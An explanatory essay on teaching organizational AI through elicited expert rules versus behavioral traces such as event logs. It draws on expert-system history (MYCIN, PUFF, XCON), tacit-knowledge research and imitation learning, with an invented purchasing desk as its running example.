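# What is lost when organizational AI learns from behavioral traces instead of elicited rules

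## Two ways to teach a machine an organization's work

Organizational AI is artificial intelligence that does part of the work of an organization, such as a company or a hospital. Many of the newer systems are agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in software, such as filling in a form and sending it on. A general-purpose model has broad knowledge from public text, but it lacks details such as how a particular office handles a late invoice or who must approve a payment. Somebody has to supply that knowledge, and there are two main ways to do it.

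One way to teach a machine an organization's work is to ask the people who do it. This is called elicitation, and its methods include interviews, thinking aloud, structured comparisons and questions about past cases. It usually produces elicited rules, which are statements of what to do under which conditions, supplied by one person and written down by another. The builders of expert systems, the rule-based AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s, worked largely this way.

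The alternative is to use behavioral traces, the records people leave as they work, such as logged clicks, messages, approvals and finished documents. Software often stores traces in an event log, a table in which each row gives a case, an activity and a time. Developers can then apply imitation learning, which trains a model on these records to choose the action that people chose in the same situation.

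A model might pick up written policy, norms, workarounds or shared errors from an organization's records. Written policy is the organization's official statement of how work is to be done. A norm is a shared standard, written or not, for what people in the organization ought to do, and it can be stricter or looser than the policy. A workaround is a deliberate departure from the prescribed way of working to get past an obstacle or reach a goal. A shared error is a mistake that many staff make in the same way, so it looks like a pattern in the records. These can be hard to tell apart in a log because each may appear as the same step recurring in the same kind of case.

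### An invented purchasing desk

A hypothetical company's purchasing desk has a written policy that requires a second approver for any purchase above $10,000. The policy is meant to prevent fraud, since an employee who made up a supplier, or took a bribe from a real one, would still need a colleague's approval to pay out a large sum. The desk's records cover 1,000 purchases, 100 of them between $10,000 and $20,000.

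An interviewer talking to the head of the desk might write down, "Above $10,000, get a second approver before the order goes out, so that no one person can send that much money to a false supplier." The note gives a condition, an action and a purpose, and it also applies to a $900,000 order of a kind the desk has never placed. The interviewer could then ask what happens when the second approver is away and the goods are urgent. The head of the desk might have a ready answer, or might say that it depends. The interviewer would probably not get an accurate count of how often any of this happens.

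The event log would look quite different. Here are two purchases from it, with the amounts and the names of the staff added to the rows:

| Purchase | Amount | Activity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | $4,300 | Ana enters request | 9:05 |
| 412 | $4,300 | Ben approves | 9:40 |
| 412 | $4,300 | Ana sends order | 9:52 |
| 413 | $14,200 | Ana enters request | 10:10 |
| 413 | $14,200 | Ben approves | 11:31 |
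| 413 | $14,200 | Chloe approves | 11:32 |
| 413 | $14,200 | Ana sends order | 11:50 |

With all 1,000 purchases in this form, an analyst could count how many of the 100 have a second approval, and see who gives it and how long it takes. The head of the desk may never have counted these things. But no row contains the word "fraud" or lists $10,000 as a limit, so the analyst would have to infer the limit from where second approvals begin. Chloe approved one minute after Ben. The rows would be the same whether she read the request closely, having heard about it earlier in the morning, or clicked because Ben already had.

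### Why the official description and the work differ

Research on real offices gives reasons to doubt that the written policy settles these matters and that the company could simply give it to the machine. Suchman (1983), in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, studied an accounting office that paid a large corporation's suppliers, work fairly similar to that of the invented desk. The official procedure had seven steps. In outline, the procurement office issues a purchase order, the receiving department marks off the goods as they arrive, and the accounting office matches the supplier's invoice against the purchase order and the receiving record, checks prices, quantities and tax, pays, and files the papers together.

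Then an overdue invoice arrived for two items of an eight-item order. The original purchase order was missing. The receiving document showed that all eight items had come, the paid file showed payment for two others, and the supplier said the overdue invoice was the last. That left four items with no record of a bill or payment. The clerk and the supervisor went through the files until the clerk noticed that one of the paid invoices was only the second page of two, and that the tax on it was too high for the goods on that page. The four items must have been on page one, so the office had already paid for them. The supervisor told the clerk to call the supplier and offer to pay the overdue bill in exchange for a copy of the missing page.

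The seven steps do not include inferring a lost page from a tax figure. Yet the finished file would look much as if the staff had followed the steps because, as Suchman observed, they pay once they have established the legitimate history and then fill in the documentation where necessary. Suchman did not regard this as faking. The staff are responsible for an orderly record, and much of their job is producing one from a disorderly case. Their goal is the "smooth flow" of the procedure.

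This complicates both ways of teaching a machine. Suchman taped the conversation because people in interviews reconstruct what they do and leave out the mess. But the office's own records had been cleaned up too, and a model that learned only from the paid file would learn the seven steps and miss the detective work. The study covers a single episode from 1979, which Suchman offered as suggestive, and the files were paper. Software today might well log the clerk's searches and the call to the supplier, but it is less likely to record why the tax mattered.

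A policy that leaves such things out isn't necessarily bad. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman compared a plan to a map. A mapmaker can omit most of the terrain because the traveler will see it, and a plan can omit most of the circumstances because the person using it will look at them to work out what the plan refers to. An experienced clerk reads the purchasing policy with the invoices, a telephone and a colleague within reach. An AI system that receives only the policy can't consult any of them.

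Later fieldwork found the same gap elsewhere. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) reviews this literature, including John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid's 1991 argument that the way people work can differ fundamentally from manuals, training programs and job descriptions. Brown and Duguid called the unofficial part "noncanonical" practice and held that much of an organization's learning happens in it. The review also covers Julian Orr's ethnography of copier technicians, who preserved knowledge of difficult cases by telling each other "war stories" about machines the official documentation did not cover.

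Li and Zhao apply the point to AI. In their view, organizations tend to give an AI system the positive rule, what one should normally do, while experienced staff also know when it fails. Their example is a customer-service policy of showing empathy to an upset customer before discussing a solution. Repeated empathy can aggravate a customer who only wants to hear the refund amount, and if nobody has recorded such a case, the system has to guess when the rule stops applying. Their account is more a diagnosis based on earlier fieldwork than a measurement, and they grant that limits in the models cause some of the failures.

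### Knowing more than one can tell

The standard objection to asking staff what they know beyond the written policy comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966, reissued in 2009) started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge here means knowledge that shows in what a person does but that the person cannot fully put into words. Polanyi's earlier article *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives examples. A cyclist may not know how she keeps her balance, or may have a quite mistaken idea of it, and still cycle without trouble. Medical students read about symptoms in textbooks but learn to diagnose at the bedside. A witness might be able to pick a man out at an identification parade, yet the likeness that the same witness could assemble from the British police's file of 550 facial features served only as one clue among others.

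Polanyi's remark has two possible readings, which lead to different advice. If it means that nobody has yet put the knowledge into words, the remedy is better questions and more patience. If it means that nobody can, further interviews waste the expert's time. Polanyi's article supports both readings. He accepts that a study of movement could discover how cyclists balance, and replies only that they knew how to do it before the study. But he also argues that every instruction leaves a gap that pupils have to bridge by their own intelligent effort, and more instructions would not obviously close it.

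The sociologist Harry Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separated the two readings by dividing tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and includes the rules of language and how to ride a bicycle through traffic. In a later reply to reviewers, *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins described relational knowledge as "tacit for no deep reason", such as when someone is keeping a secret or does not realize what the other person needs to hear. People can in principle make relational knowledge explicit, and somatic knowledge too, since science may work out how the body does it. Collins thought this impossible for collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", though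 he allowed that some genius might yet explain the social.

At the purchasing desk, relational knowledge might be a clerk knowing that one supplier always bills freight separately, but never mentioning it because no one asked. Collective knowledge might be the sense of how urgent a request must be to justify interrupting the second approver at lunch, which depends on the office and changes as the office does. Collins similarly argued that a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but that judging how far a loaf can fall short and still be acceptable draws on collective knowledge.

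In practice, the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to someone who lacks them, so an expert's silence in an interview is weak evidence that the knowledge cannot be put into words. A machine may still be able to learn what people cannot write down. Language models have learned many rules of language from text without anyone first spelling those rules out. It is much less certain that a model could learn the customs of a single office from a thousand purchases.

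*Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), a Straits Times column by Sarah O'Connor, describes a test at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, which wanted language models to pick out the news stories and financial documents relevant to its investment decisions. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT were right only about 50 percent of the time, and improving the written instructions did not help. The firm then used its own experts and data to fine-tune a smaller model (train it further for this one task), and accuracy rose to about 85 percent. This fits Polanyi well, but the experts took an active part in the training, so the test does not cleanly compare asking with recording.

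Companies now have both a motive and the means to teach AI from records of their employees' work. According to InternetUA's *Кожен ваш клік може навчати штучний інтелект* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on reporting by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, language models have already used most of the good public text, so companies are turning to the documents, correspondence and decisions of real employees. Thousands of employers already track their workers' whereabouts, productivity and communications, as Bussewitz (2026) reported in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*. Anthropic's Claude Tag, which Montti (2026) described in *Anthropic's @Claude Enters Workplace As A Slack Channel Coworker*, joins a team's message channels and remembers the conversations. Meta has logged its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its models, according to Toohey (2026)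 in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Interviewing an expert takes an afternoon, but the logs already exist, so a company can easily end up teaching from traces without having decided to. An agent that learns the wrong habit from the purchasing desk will then act on it and misspend the company's money.

The invented company therefore has four questions to answer before it trains a model on its 1,000 purchases. What would the model learn that the head of the desk could never have told an interviewer? What would it miss, given that the log contains nothing about fraud? Which habits of Ana, Ben and Chloe would it copy by mistake because they were frequent and nobody had marked them as wrong? Once the model starts approving purchases, would it serve the aims of the managers who wrote the policy or of the staff who were trying to get through the day's orders?

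## How experts' rules are elicited, and what gets lost on the way

The invented company could ask the head of the purchasing desk for the rules before turning to the log. Many people have tried this. In 1965 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and two Stanford colleagues started DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. They came to think that general reasoning methods were too weak for the job and that the program's performance depended on chemists' specialist knowledge. For the few families of molecules where chemists had supplied that knowledge, DENDRAL was usually faster and more accurate than human experts.

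In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) called the person who had to get the knowledge out of the chemists the knowledge engineer. He agreed with Polanyi up to a point, writing that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing" and keeps much of this knowledge private because he is unable, not unwilling, to share it. But Feigenbaum thought that a second person could uncover the private part by working through many specific problems with the expert.

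### Choosing an expert and asking

Companies did not always pick the right expert. D'Agapeyeff's *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* draws on some 2,000 knowledge bases (collections of rules for a program to apply) built with his firm's software in the 1980s. Managers often proposed someone from head office, who might not know the practitioners' tricks. Experienced coal mine workers, for instance, took extreme care to keep dirt out of a machine's control unit, because opening the unit could mean hauling the machine out of the mine for cleaning. Ana, at the purchasing desk, may well know more of the tricks of purchasing than her boss does.

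The knowledge engineer would then read up on the field and interview the expert, at first mainly to learn the vocabulary and the kinds of cases that come up. D'Agapeyeff considered interviews a dubious source of rules of thumb unless the expert had something to react to. Interviews could also miss whole topics. He recalled a project in its last stages when a chance remark revealed that there were "blue widgets", which the knowledge engineer had never heard of.

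In a think-aloud session, the expert says whatever comes to mind while handling a case, and the engineer then goes through the transcript for the facts the expert looked at and the inferences drawn from them. The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that such talk is reasonable evidence of what a person is attending to at that moment, and better evidence than a later answer to a "why" question. Experts tend not to mention steps that have become automatic.

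A repertory grid, which comes from the psychologist George Kelly's work in the 1950s, is a structured way of comparing things. The engineer might name three suppliers and ask Ana how two of them are alike and different from the third. If she says that two send clean invoices and the other needs chasing, those answers become the two ends of a scale on which she rates every supplier. Other sets of three produce more scales. If the suppliers who need chasing are also the ones who bill freight separately, the engineer has a possible rule to check with her. Grids are good at bringing out distinctions that people use without naming them, but they reveal little about the order in which people do things.

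Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s, partly through interviews with fire commanders. The interviewer asks the person to describe a difficult incident they handled, draws up a timeline and marks the points where events could have gone differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what the person noticed, what they were trying to achieve and what else they considered. The interviewer then asks what they would have done if some detail had been different. The method depends on the person's memory of the incident, though an interviewer could also bring a log of the case.

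It is hard to tell how much companies used the more elaborate methods. *The problem of knowledge elicitation*, a journal editorial from the period, described an "army of research workers" studying these methods but found it very unclear whether industry was using the results.

### Writing the rules and testing them

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, shows a user adding a rule to an early version. The user typed four conditions in simple English, including that the organism was a gram-negative rod (a rod-shaped bacterium that reacts to a standard stain in a certain way), then a conclusion and a certainty of 9 out of 10. The program split the gram-negative rod condition in two, one for the stain and one for the shape, and printed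 its version of the rule for the user to accept or reject.

The builders had hoped experts could write each rule without looking at the others. But some experts needed to see similar rules before they could rate the certainty of their own, since it is hard to know what a certainty of 9 out of 10 means without something to compare it to. Some also needed to know how the program would use the rule.

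Most of the work came after this, in a loop. The engineer made the changes the expert asked for and reran old cases, and the two discussed any that now came out wrong. The expert then tried new cases until one failed, and they started again. Feigenbaum reports that the team behind PUFF, a program that interpreted lung-function tests, drew 55 rules from 100 carefully chosen cases. This took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and under ten person-weeks of the engineers'. The expert was "sometimes surprised, sometimes frustrated" by gaps in the rules, and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from what he had told the engineers. On 150 further cases, PUFF and the expert agreed about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the team required.

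Much of elicitation consisted of showing experts a program's mistakes, though people often describe it as interviewing. An expert who can't list the rules on request may still spot a wrong answer immediately and say what is wrong with it.

### A rule from MYCIN, and how the program explained itself

Here is MYCIN's rule 85, reworded slightly:

> IF the sample came from the blood, AND the organism is gram-negative, AND it is rod-shaped, AND the patient's defenses against infection are weakened, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

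The number is the expert's confidence in the rule. MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion. It found the rules that could establish the conclusion and checked their conditions one by one, either by asking the doctor or by using other rules. Because the program kept track of this chain, it could show the doctor any part of it.

In one consultation that Feigenbaum reproduced, the program asked whether the patient had caught the infection in the hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and the program displayed rule 37, the rule it was applying. Three of the rule's conditions already held, and if the infection had also started outside the hospital, there would be strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the enterobacteriaceae family. The doctor then asked HOW the program had established one of those three conditions, and it cited rule 27. The doctor also asked why it had not considered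 streptococcus. Rule 33 could have led to that conclusion, but it required a round bacterium and this one was a rod.

Feigenbaum believed that without these explanations, doctors would not have accepted MYCIN and the experts would have contributed much less. In a preliminary test outside the clinic, a majority of expert judges rated the program's decisions the same as or as good as their own in 90 percent of cases. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use, so his claim about acceptance was largely untested.

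### The bottleneck

Feigenbaum called acquiring expert knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building such programs, and the phrase stuck. The best-documented case is probably R1, later called XCON, which the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check customers' orders and lay out the components. DEC let customers choose from hundreds of parts, so most computer systems were unique, and many orders lacked something essential.

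In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott described how he built R1. He started with two manuals and a DEC engineer who had already broken the task into parts. After three person-months he had 250 rules, which could handle simple orders, and he guessed that this was about half of what the program needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, because the special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

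Six experts then checked the program's output on 50 recent orders, found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and were very impressed. DEC put the program to work, and between May and December 1980 its plants filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. McDermott sorted the problems into five classes of roughly equal size. One was wrong configuration knowledge, another was missing configuration knowledge, and a third was confusion by the person reporting. If each report described one problem, the rules were wrong or incomplete for about one order in six. McDermott later thought the program had been "a very inexperienced configurer" when it passed its test and had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

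The number of rules kept growing after DEC took over the program. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984), an account of the handover from inside the company, reports that DEC's own group needed about a year and a lot of help from McDermott's university before it could maintain the system. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by then about half the rules were changing every year and the program was getting harder to modify.

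| Date | Rules in R1/XCON | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Demonstration |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for testing at DEC |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a rewrite that removed redundant rules |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at DEC's US plants |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Maintained by DEC |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half changing each year |

Part of this came from changes in DEC's products rather than from elicitation. Wright (1993) cites DEC's own estimate that 40 to 50 percent of the program's product knowledge changed each year. A model trained on DEC's order records would have had a similar problem, because last year's orders would not include parts introduced since then.

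D'Agapeyeff thought that researchers exaggerated the bottleneck. His firm once got 18 general practitioners to spend a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine conditions, and they agreed on draft rules. He thought the hard part was getting started, and wrote that an expert who is confident, comfortable and well prompted "will exhaust any knowledge engineer". He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he sold the software. But PUFF's 50 hours support his view. The two accounts are compatible, because a narrow, fairly stable task may need only a few weeks of asking, while a task with thousands of interacting parts that change every year needs a permanent staff. The purchasing desk's task is probably closer to PUFF's.

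### What experts leave out

The figures above count the rules that experts supplied. The rules they left out are harder to count, because that requires a more complete list to compare against. For *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Richard Clark and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons to describe an emergency procedure for placing a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged artery in the leg. Four described it from memory, five had instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one went through a structured interview about the decisions at each step. Another surgeon checked the description that came out of the interview. Surgeons describing the procedure unaided left out nearly 70 percent of the necessary decision steps in that description.

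The study covered only one procedure and a handful of surgeons. It also used an interview as its benchmark, so a step that every surgeon forgets would not be counted as missing, and the 70 percent is, if anything, an underestimate. The study also suggests that much of the loss comes from how people ask, since one surgeon with a skilled interviewer gave a fuller account than several without one.

D'Agapeyeff found that experts sometimes talked only about special cases and left out general rules because they regarded them as "blindingly obvious". Asking about these rules can annoy an expert, but D'Agapeyeff warned that a project could depend on doing so.

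An expert may not think of an exception until a case raises it. For two parts of the configuration task, DEC's experts "swore (falsely, it turned out)" that they had told McDermott everything relevant, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures and later had to replace them with rules. D'Agapeyeff often saw an expert react to a program's error by stating, apparently without thought, a rule whose factors were completely new to the engineer. Testing on many cases therefore helps, but it can bring out only the exceptions that those cases involve.

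People also give reasons that played no part in what they did. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their own studies, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left, yet no one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain their behavior often offer a cause that seems plausible, without looking inward. If an interviewer asks Chloe why she approved purchase 413 after one minute, she may say that she checked the supplier, and sincerely believe it.

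Diagnosing lung disease is very different from choosing between identical stockings, because the experts have years of practice and some feedback. Even a reason made up afterwards can still make a good rule. PUFF's rules may or may not describe how the expert reasoned, but they matched his diagnoses on cases he had not used when writing them. If the company only wants correct decisions from its machine, it can test the rules and not worry too much about where they came from, but it should be more careful about using them to explain why its staff do what they do.

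Knowledge engineers also lost knowledge by not writing it down. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years observing people who built expert systems and described their habits in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993). The engineers tended to treat knowledge as something inside one person's head that could be extracted and stated as rules, and they relied more on what experts said about their work than on watching them do it. They did not regard the social and practical side of the work as knowledge. Forsythe noticed that they described their own jobs similarly, counting programming as real work and leaving out much of the talking and organizing that filled their days.

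At the purchasing desk, Ana might call Chloe before a big request arrives so that it doesn't sit in a queue all day. An engineer looking for rules about amounts and approvals could hear about the call and not write it down. Forsythe's description doesn't fit every practitioner. D'Agapeyeff insisted on finding people who knew the practical tricks, which shows that some were aware of the problem.

Something similar happened with R1. About a fifth of DEC's orders were incomplete, and DEC had wanted the program partly because it could add the missing components. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that this made the program less useful. The plant assembled what it could from an incomplete order and contacted the customer about the rest, so it couldn't work from a layout that included parts the customer hadn't ordered. McDermott, who had been working on the program for a year and a half, was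 shocked. Once they knew about the problem, he and two DEC colleagues fixed it in less than a person-month.

### Rules without reasons

A rule elicited from an expert can leave out its purpose. William Clancey found this when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, work he analyzed in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). One rule barred the program from prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. The reason is that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolor the teeth. The doctors who supplied the rule presumably knew this, but the rule did not include it. A student who typed WHY would see the same rule, or the rule above it in the chain, but not the medical reason.

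Other knowledge was hidden in the order of the conditions. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before checking whether the patient was an alcoholic. The age check was there to keep the program from asking whether a small child drank too much, but nothing in the rule distinguished it from the conditions included for medical reasons.

MYCIN could do without the reasons behind its rules as long as its cases were ordinary, but the reasons matter in unusual cases. A doctor treating a six-year-old for a deadly infection when no other drug works would accept stained teeth, and knows enough to see the trade-off. Someone who has only the rule can obey it or break it, but can't weigh that trade-off. A note at the purchasing desk that reads "above $10,000, get a second approver" would also leave out the reason. The head of the desk mentioned fraud in the interview imagined earlier, but a hurried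 interviewer could have stopped writing before that, or had a form with no box for it.

### What asking can supply

Even so, an interviewer can ask an expert for the purpose of a rule, which logs don't record. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) transcripts of a meeting of expert-systems pioneers, Feigenbaum said that when his team went to a doctor they wanted "a gold bar", with the expertise and the rules of good judgment packaged together, whereas machine learning collects "gold dust" and needs 100,000 grains of it. His former colleague Peter Friedland added that PUFF's cases would not have been enough with diagnoses alone. Each case also included the doctor's explanation of the diagnosis.

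An expert can also state prohibitions. Medical records might contain no child under eight on tetracycline, but they would not show whether doctors had avoided the drug or never needed it. An expert can explain when a rule can be relaxed, too. D'Agapeyeff describes a bank's program for handling the estates of people who had died. The law reduced the formalities for estates worth less than £5,000. A conventional program would have applied that limit exactly, but an expert would treat an estate of £5,200 like one under the limit, since the bank already had safeguards for estates up to £5,000. An analyst working only from records might assume that a few estates slightly over the limit had been handled this way by mistake.

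In the bank example, the expert's rule departs from the law, which shows that asking people for their rules can pass workarounds on to a machine just as copying their behavior can. But when people are asked, a particular person has stated the workaround and given a reason for it, so a manager or a lawyer can object. That person can also answer follow-up questions later, if they still work there and are still willing. Vlaanderen (1990), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, noted that cooperation became less reliable once companies started building these programs to replace the experts they were interviewing.

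### Language models as interviewers

Language models have made elicited rules easier to use. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens project that interviewed two experts for 60 to 90 minutes each about how to plot the results of engineering simulations. The team turned firm rules, such as first checking whether the simulation has converged, into code and put looser design advice into the model's instructions. On a scale from 0 to 3, evaluators gave the resulting agent's output an average of 2.60. A version that could look up reference material but had no expert rules got 0.85. A few hours of interviews evidently improved the output a lot. However, the experts had clear rules ready to state, and the scores do not measure what they left out.

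The interviewers in that project were human, but a language model could also do the interviewing. At the same 2018 meeting, in a session on why expert systems declined, Reid Smith, who had managed knowledge programs at the oil-services company Schlumberger, suggested that the software vendors of the 1980s had offered little help with getting the knowledge in, which was most of the work (Computer History Museum transcript). A model can ask hundreds of employees the obvious questions that a human interviewer might be embarrassed to ask, draft a rule on the spot and run it on a case while the expert watches. But it might also make the results worse, because it could fill a gap with something plausible about purchasing in general that is not true of this desk, where a human engineer who knew nothing about purchasing would have to ask.

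Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, tested an interviewing agent in simulated companies of 20 to 200 employees. The agent had to write a description of a data table. One employee initially knew everything about the table, and the researchers used a model from epidemiology to spread pieces of that knowledge through the company. The agent began near the bottom of the hierarchy. After each answer, it revised and scored its description, listed the gaps, and decided whether to continue with the same person or move on to someone else, often a colleague the person had recommended.

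The agent achieved "full-knowledge recall" in 820 of 864 runs (94.9 percent), but this required only that the final description mention every column of the table, and the agent had the column names from the start. A language model acting as judge gave the column descriptions 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original but only 2.65 for coherence. The agent's average score for its own work fell from 7.43 to 6.75 out of 10 when it could see the correct description. But it often produced a good description without reaching the employee who knew everything, which suggests that such an agent could navigate a company and piece together scattered facts.

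The employees were language models too, and each had a written list of the facts it knew. The simulation therefore provides almost no evidence about the losses described above, because everything there was to learn was already in words. No simulated employee had done a task so often that the steps had become automatic, thought a rule too obvious to mention, or worried about being replaced. Zuin and colleagues have begun testing the agent on real staff at Kunumi, the Brazilian company where they work, and report better documentation in preliminary results, but give no figures. A more informative test would repeat Clark's comparison with a model asking the questions, and count how many of the surgeons' missing decisions it recovers.

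## How recorded work becomes a model

Some builders of expert systems hoped to skip most of the interviewing. The British computer scientist Donald Michie argued that experts are far better at deciding cases than at stating rules, so a program should infer the rules from their decisions. Ross Quinlan wrote such a program, ID3, after Michie set him a problem about chess endgames. *Induction of decision trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes the method. ID3 starts with examples, each with a list of attributes and a decision. It finds the attribute that best separates the decisions, splits the examples on it, and repeats the search within each group. The result is a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in a decision.

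Suppose 80 of the purchasing desk's 100 purchases above $10,000 have a second approval, and none of the 900 smaller ones do. Quinlan used entropy to measure how mixed a group is. If a share p of the group has one decision and the rest have the other, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when all the decisions agree and 1 when they split evenly. Second approvals occur in 8 percent of all purchases, so the entropy is 0.40. After a split at $10,000, it is 0 for the small purchases and 0.72 for the large ones, with an average of 0.07 weighted by the number of purchases. Splitting by who entered the request would probably leave the average near 0.40. ID3 itself worked with categories, but a successor that could handle numbers would put the amount at the top of the tree and so find the $10,000 limit, even though it isn't recorded in any row of the log.

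In *Some comments on rule induction*, Bratko and Michie (1987) cited an early experiment on soybean diseases. An expert's handwritten rules diagnosed 83 percent of the test cases correctly, while rules that a program induced from the expert's examples got over 99 percent. Michie was a director of the firm that sold Expert-Ease, an induction package for personal computers. He and Bratko were replying to Bloomfield, who doubted in *Capturing expertise by rule induction* that experts who can't state their rules are any better at choosing a representative set of examples or naming the attributes that matter. Bloomfield had tested Expert-Ease on ten points, each labeled by whether it lay on the line where X equals Y. The program missed the obvious rule and divided the plane into patches of "yes" and "no".

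Bratko and Michie answered that no rule can go beyond the terms available to it, whether a person or a program writes it. This is true, but an expert in an interview can introduce a new term. For example, the head of the purchasing desk can say "unless the second approver is away". The log has no column for absences, so a program can't induce a rule about them.

### From a click to a case

An expert still chose the soybean examples. With behavioral traces, the examples are whatever happened at work, and the people who prepare the data make most of the choices.

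A screen recorder starts with raw input, such as a click at a certain point on the screen at 11:32, which must be processed before it means anything. *Work2Skill* (2026) presents a system for teaching agents from recorded demonstrations. The system's recorder puts the video, mouse and keyboard on one timeline and groups the input into actions such as drags and shortcuts. It then looks up the control under the pointer in the accessibility tree, a list of on-screen elements that many programs provide for screen readers, so that a pair of coordinates can become "Chloe clicks Approve".

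More often, a company would begin with the logs its software already keeps. *Privacy and Confidentiality in Process Mining* (Elkoumy, Fahrenkrog-Petersen et al., 2021) uses an invented hospital as an example. The hospital's information system supplies most of the log's rows, but staff arrange referrals by email, so the hospital also collects messages from its mail server and uses text mining to match them to activities. Grouping the rows by patient and sorting them by time gives one sequence per visit, such as register, visit, blood test, discharge.

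Phone calls and corridor talk are lost at this stage. When Ana calls Chloe to warn her about a big request, the call adds no row to the log, and neither does anything Ana works out on paper. What counts as a case also matters. If Ana split a $14,000 purchase into two $7,000 orders, grouping by order number would show two ordinary small purchases, while grouping by supplier and week would show them together.

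Next, someone decides which cases to keep. *Work2Skill* discarded demonstrations that left out key operations or ended in the wrong state. This makes sense for teaching a clean procedure, but it removes the cases that show how the work goes wrong. Options that people considered and rejected are mostly missing even before this filtering. If Ben persuades Ana over coffee not to use a supplier, there is no purchase and therefore no case.

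The developers also need a right answer for each case. In imitation learning, it is what the person did. They can instead label cases by how they turned out, as Nguyen, Dumas and colleagues (2016) did with several real logs in *Business Process Deviance Mining*. In one hospital's log, chest-pain visits that lasted more than 180 minutes counted as deviant. In an insurer's log, the limit was 30 days, which made 62 percent of the claims deviant. Nguyen and colleagues used the labels to explain the slow cases, not to train agents, but a developer could use the same labels to pick examples for a model to copy. At the purchasing desk, purchase 412 took 47 minutes and purchase 413, with its second approval, took 100. Keeping only the fast cases would tend to remove the large purchases where staff had followed the policy.

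### Process discovery

Process discovery uses an event log to draw a map of the work. Its simplest methods count how often each activity directly follows another and turn each count into an arrow on the map. At the purchasing desk, a first approval follows the request 1,000 times. The order comes next 920 times, and a second approval comes next 80 times.

A map with every path that staff ever took is usually unreadable, so analysts drop the rare ones. The second approval is the company's main protection against fraud, but it occurs in only 8 percent of cases because most purchases are small, so a cutoff at 10 percent would remove it from the map. An analyst could map the large purchases separately, but only after learning that the amount matters. Frequency cutoffs are common in related work. For example, Nguyen and colleagues set a minimum frequency of 0.25 when they searched their logs for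 patterns.

Analysts can then compare individual cases with the map, a step called conformance checking. In the example from Elkoumy and colleagues, two of the three patients stayed in the hospital and had blood tests there. The map therefore placed blood tests with hospital stays, and the check flagged the third patient's test as one that "should not have been performed". That "should" was based entirely on what happened to the other two patients, and no doctor had objected to the test. Checking the cases against the hospital's written policy would be a different comparison, though the software might present the result the same way.

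### Imitation learning

Imitation learning produces a model that can act, whereas process discovery produces a map for people to read. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a 1992 experiment in which three people each flew a simulated plane 30 times along a set route. Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator logged the movement along with readings such as airspeed and altitude, about 90,000 events in all. A successor to the ID3 algorithm turned these records into rules for an autopilot that could fly the route and land.

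A pilot reacts to something that happened at least a second earlier, or to something about to happen, and the researchers had "no way of knowing" what it was. They settled for pairing each action with the state of the plane a little earlier. Chloe's approval of purchase 413 presents the same problem, since she may have been responding to a conversation an hour earlier.

They also trained a separate autopilot for each person, because one pilot might hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators. A company that pools all its clerks' records will mix their styles.

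Current systems use neural networks in place of decision trees, and training usually maximizes this sum:

> L(θ) = Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ)

Here i numbers the recorded decisions, sᵢ is the situation as the log describes it, and aᵢ is the action the person took. θ stands for the model's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. p(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ) is the probability the model gives to the recorded action in that situation, and Σᵢ adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over all the decisions. The product of the probabilities is the chance that the model reproduces the whole record, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, which is easier to work with. The formula has no term for whether an action was wise or allowed, or for why the person took it.

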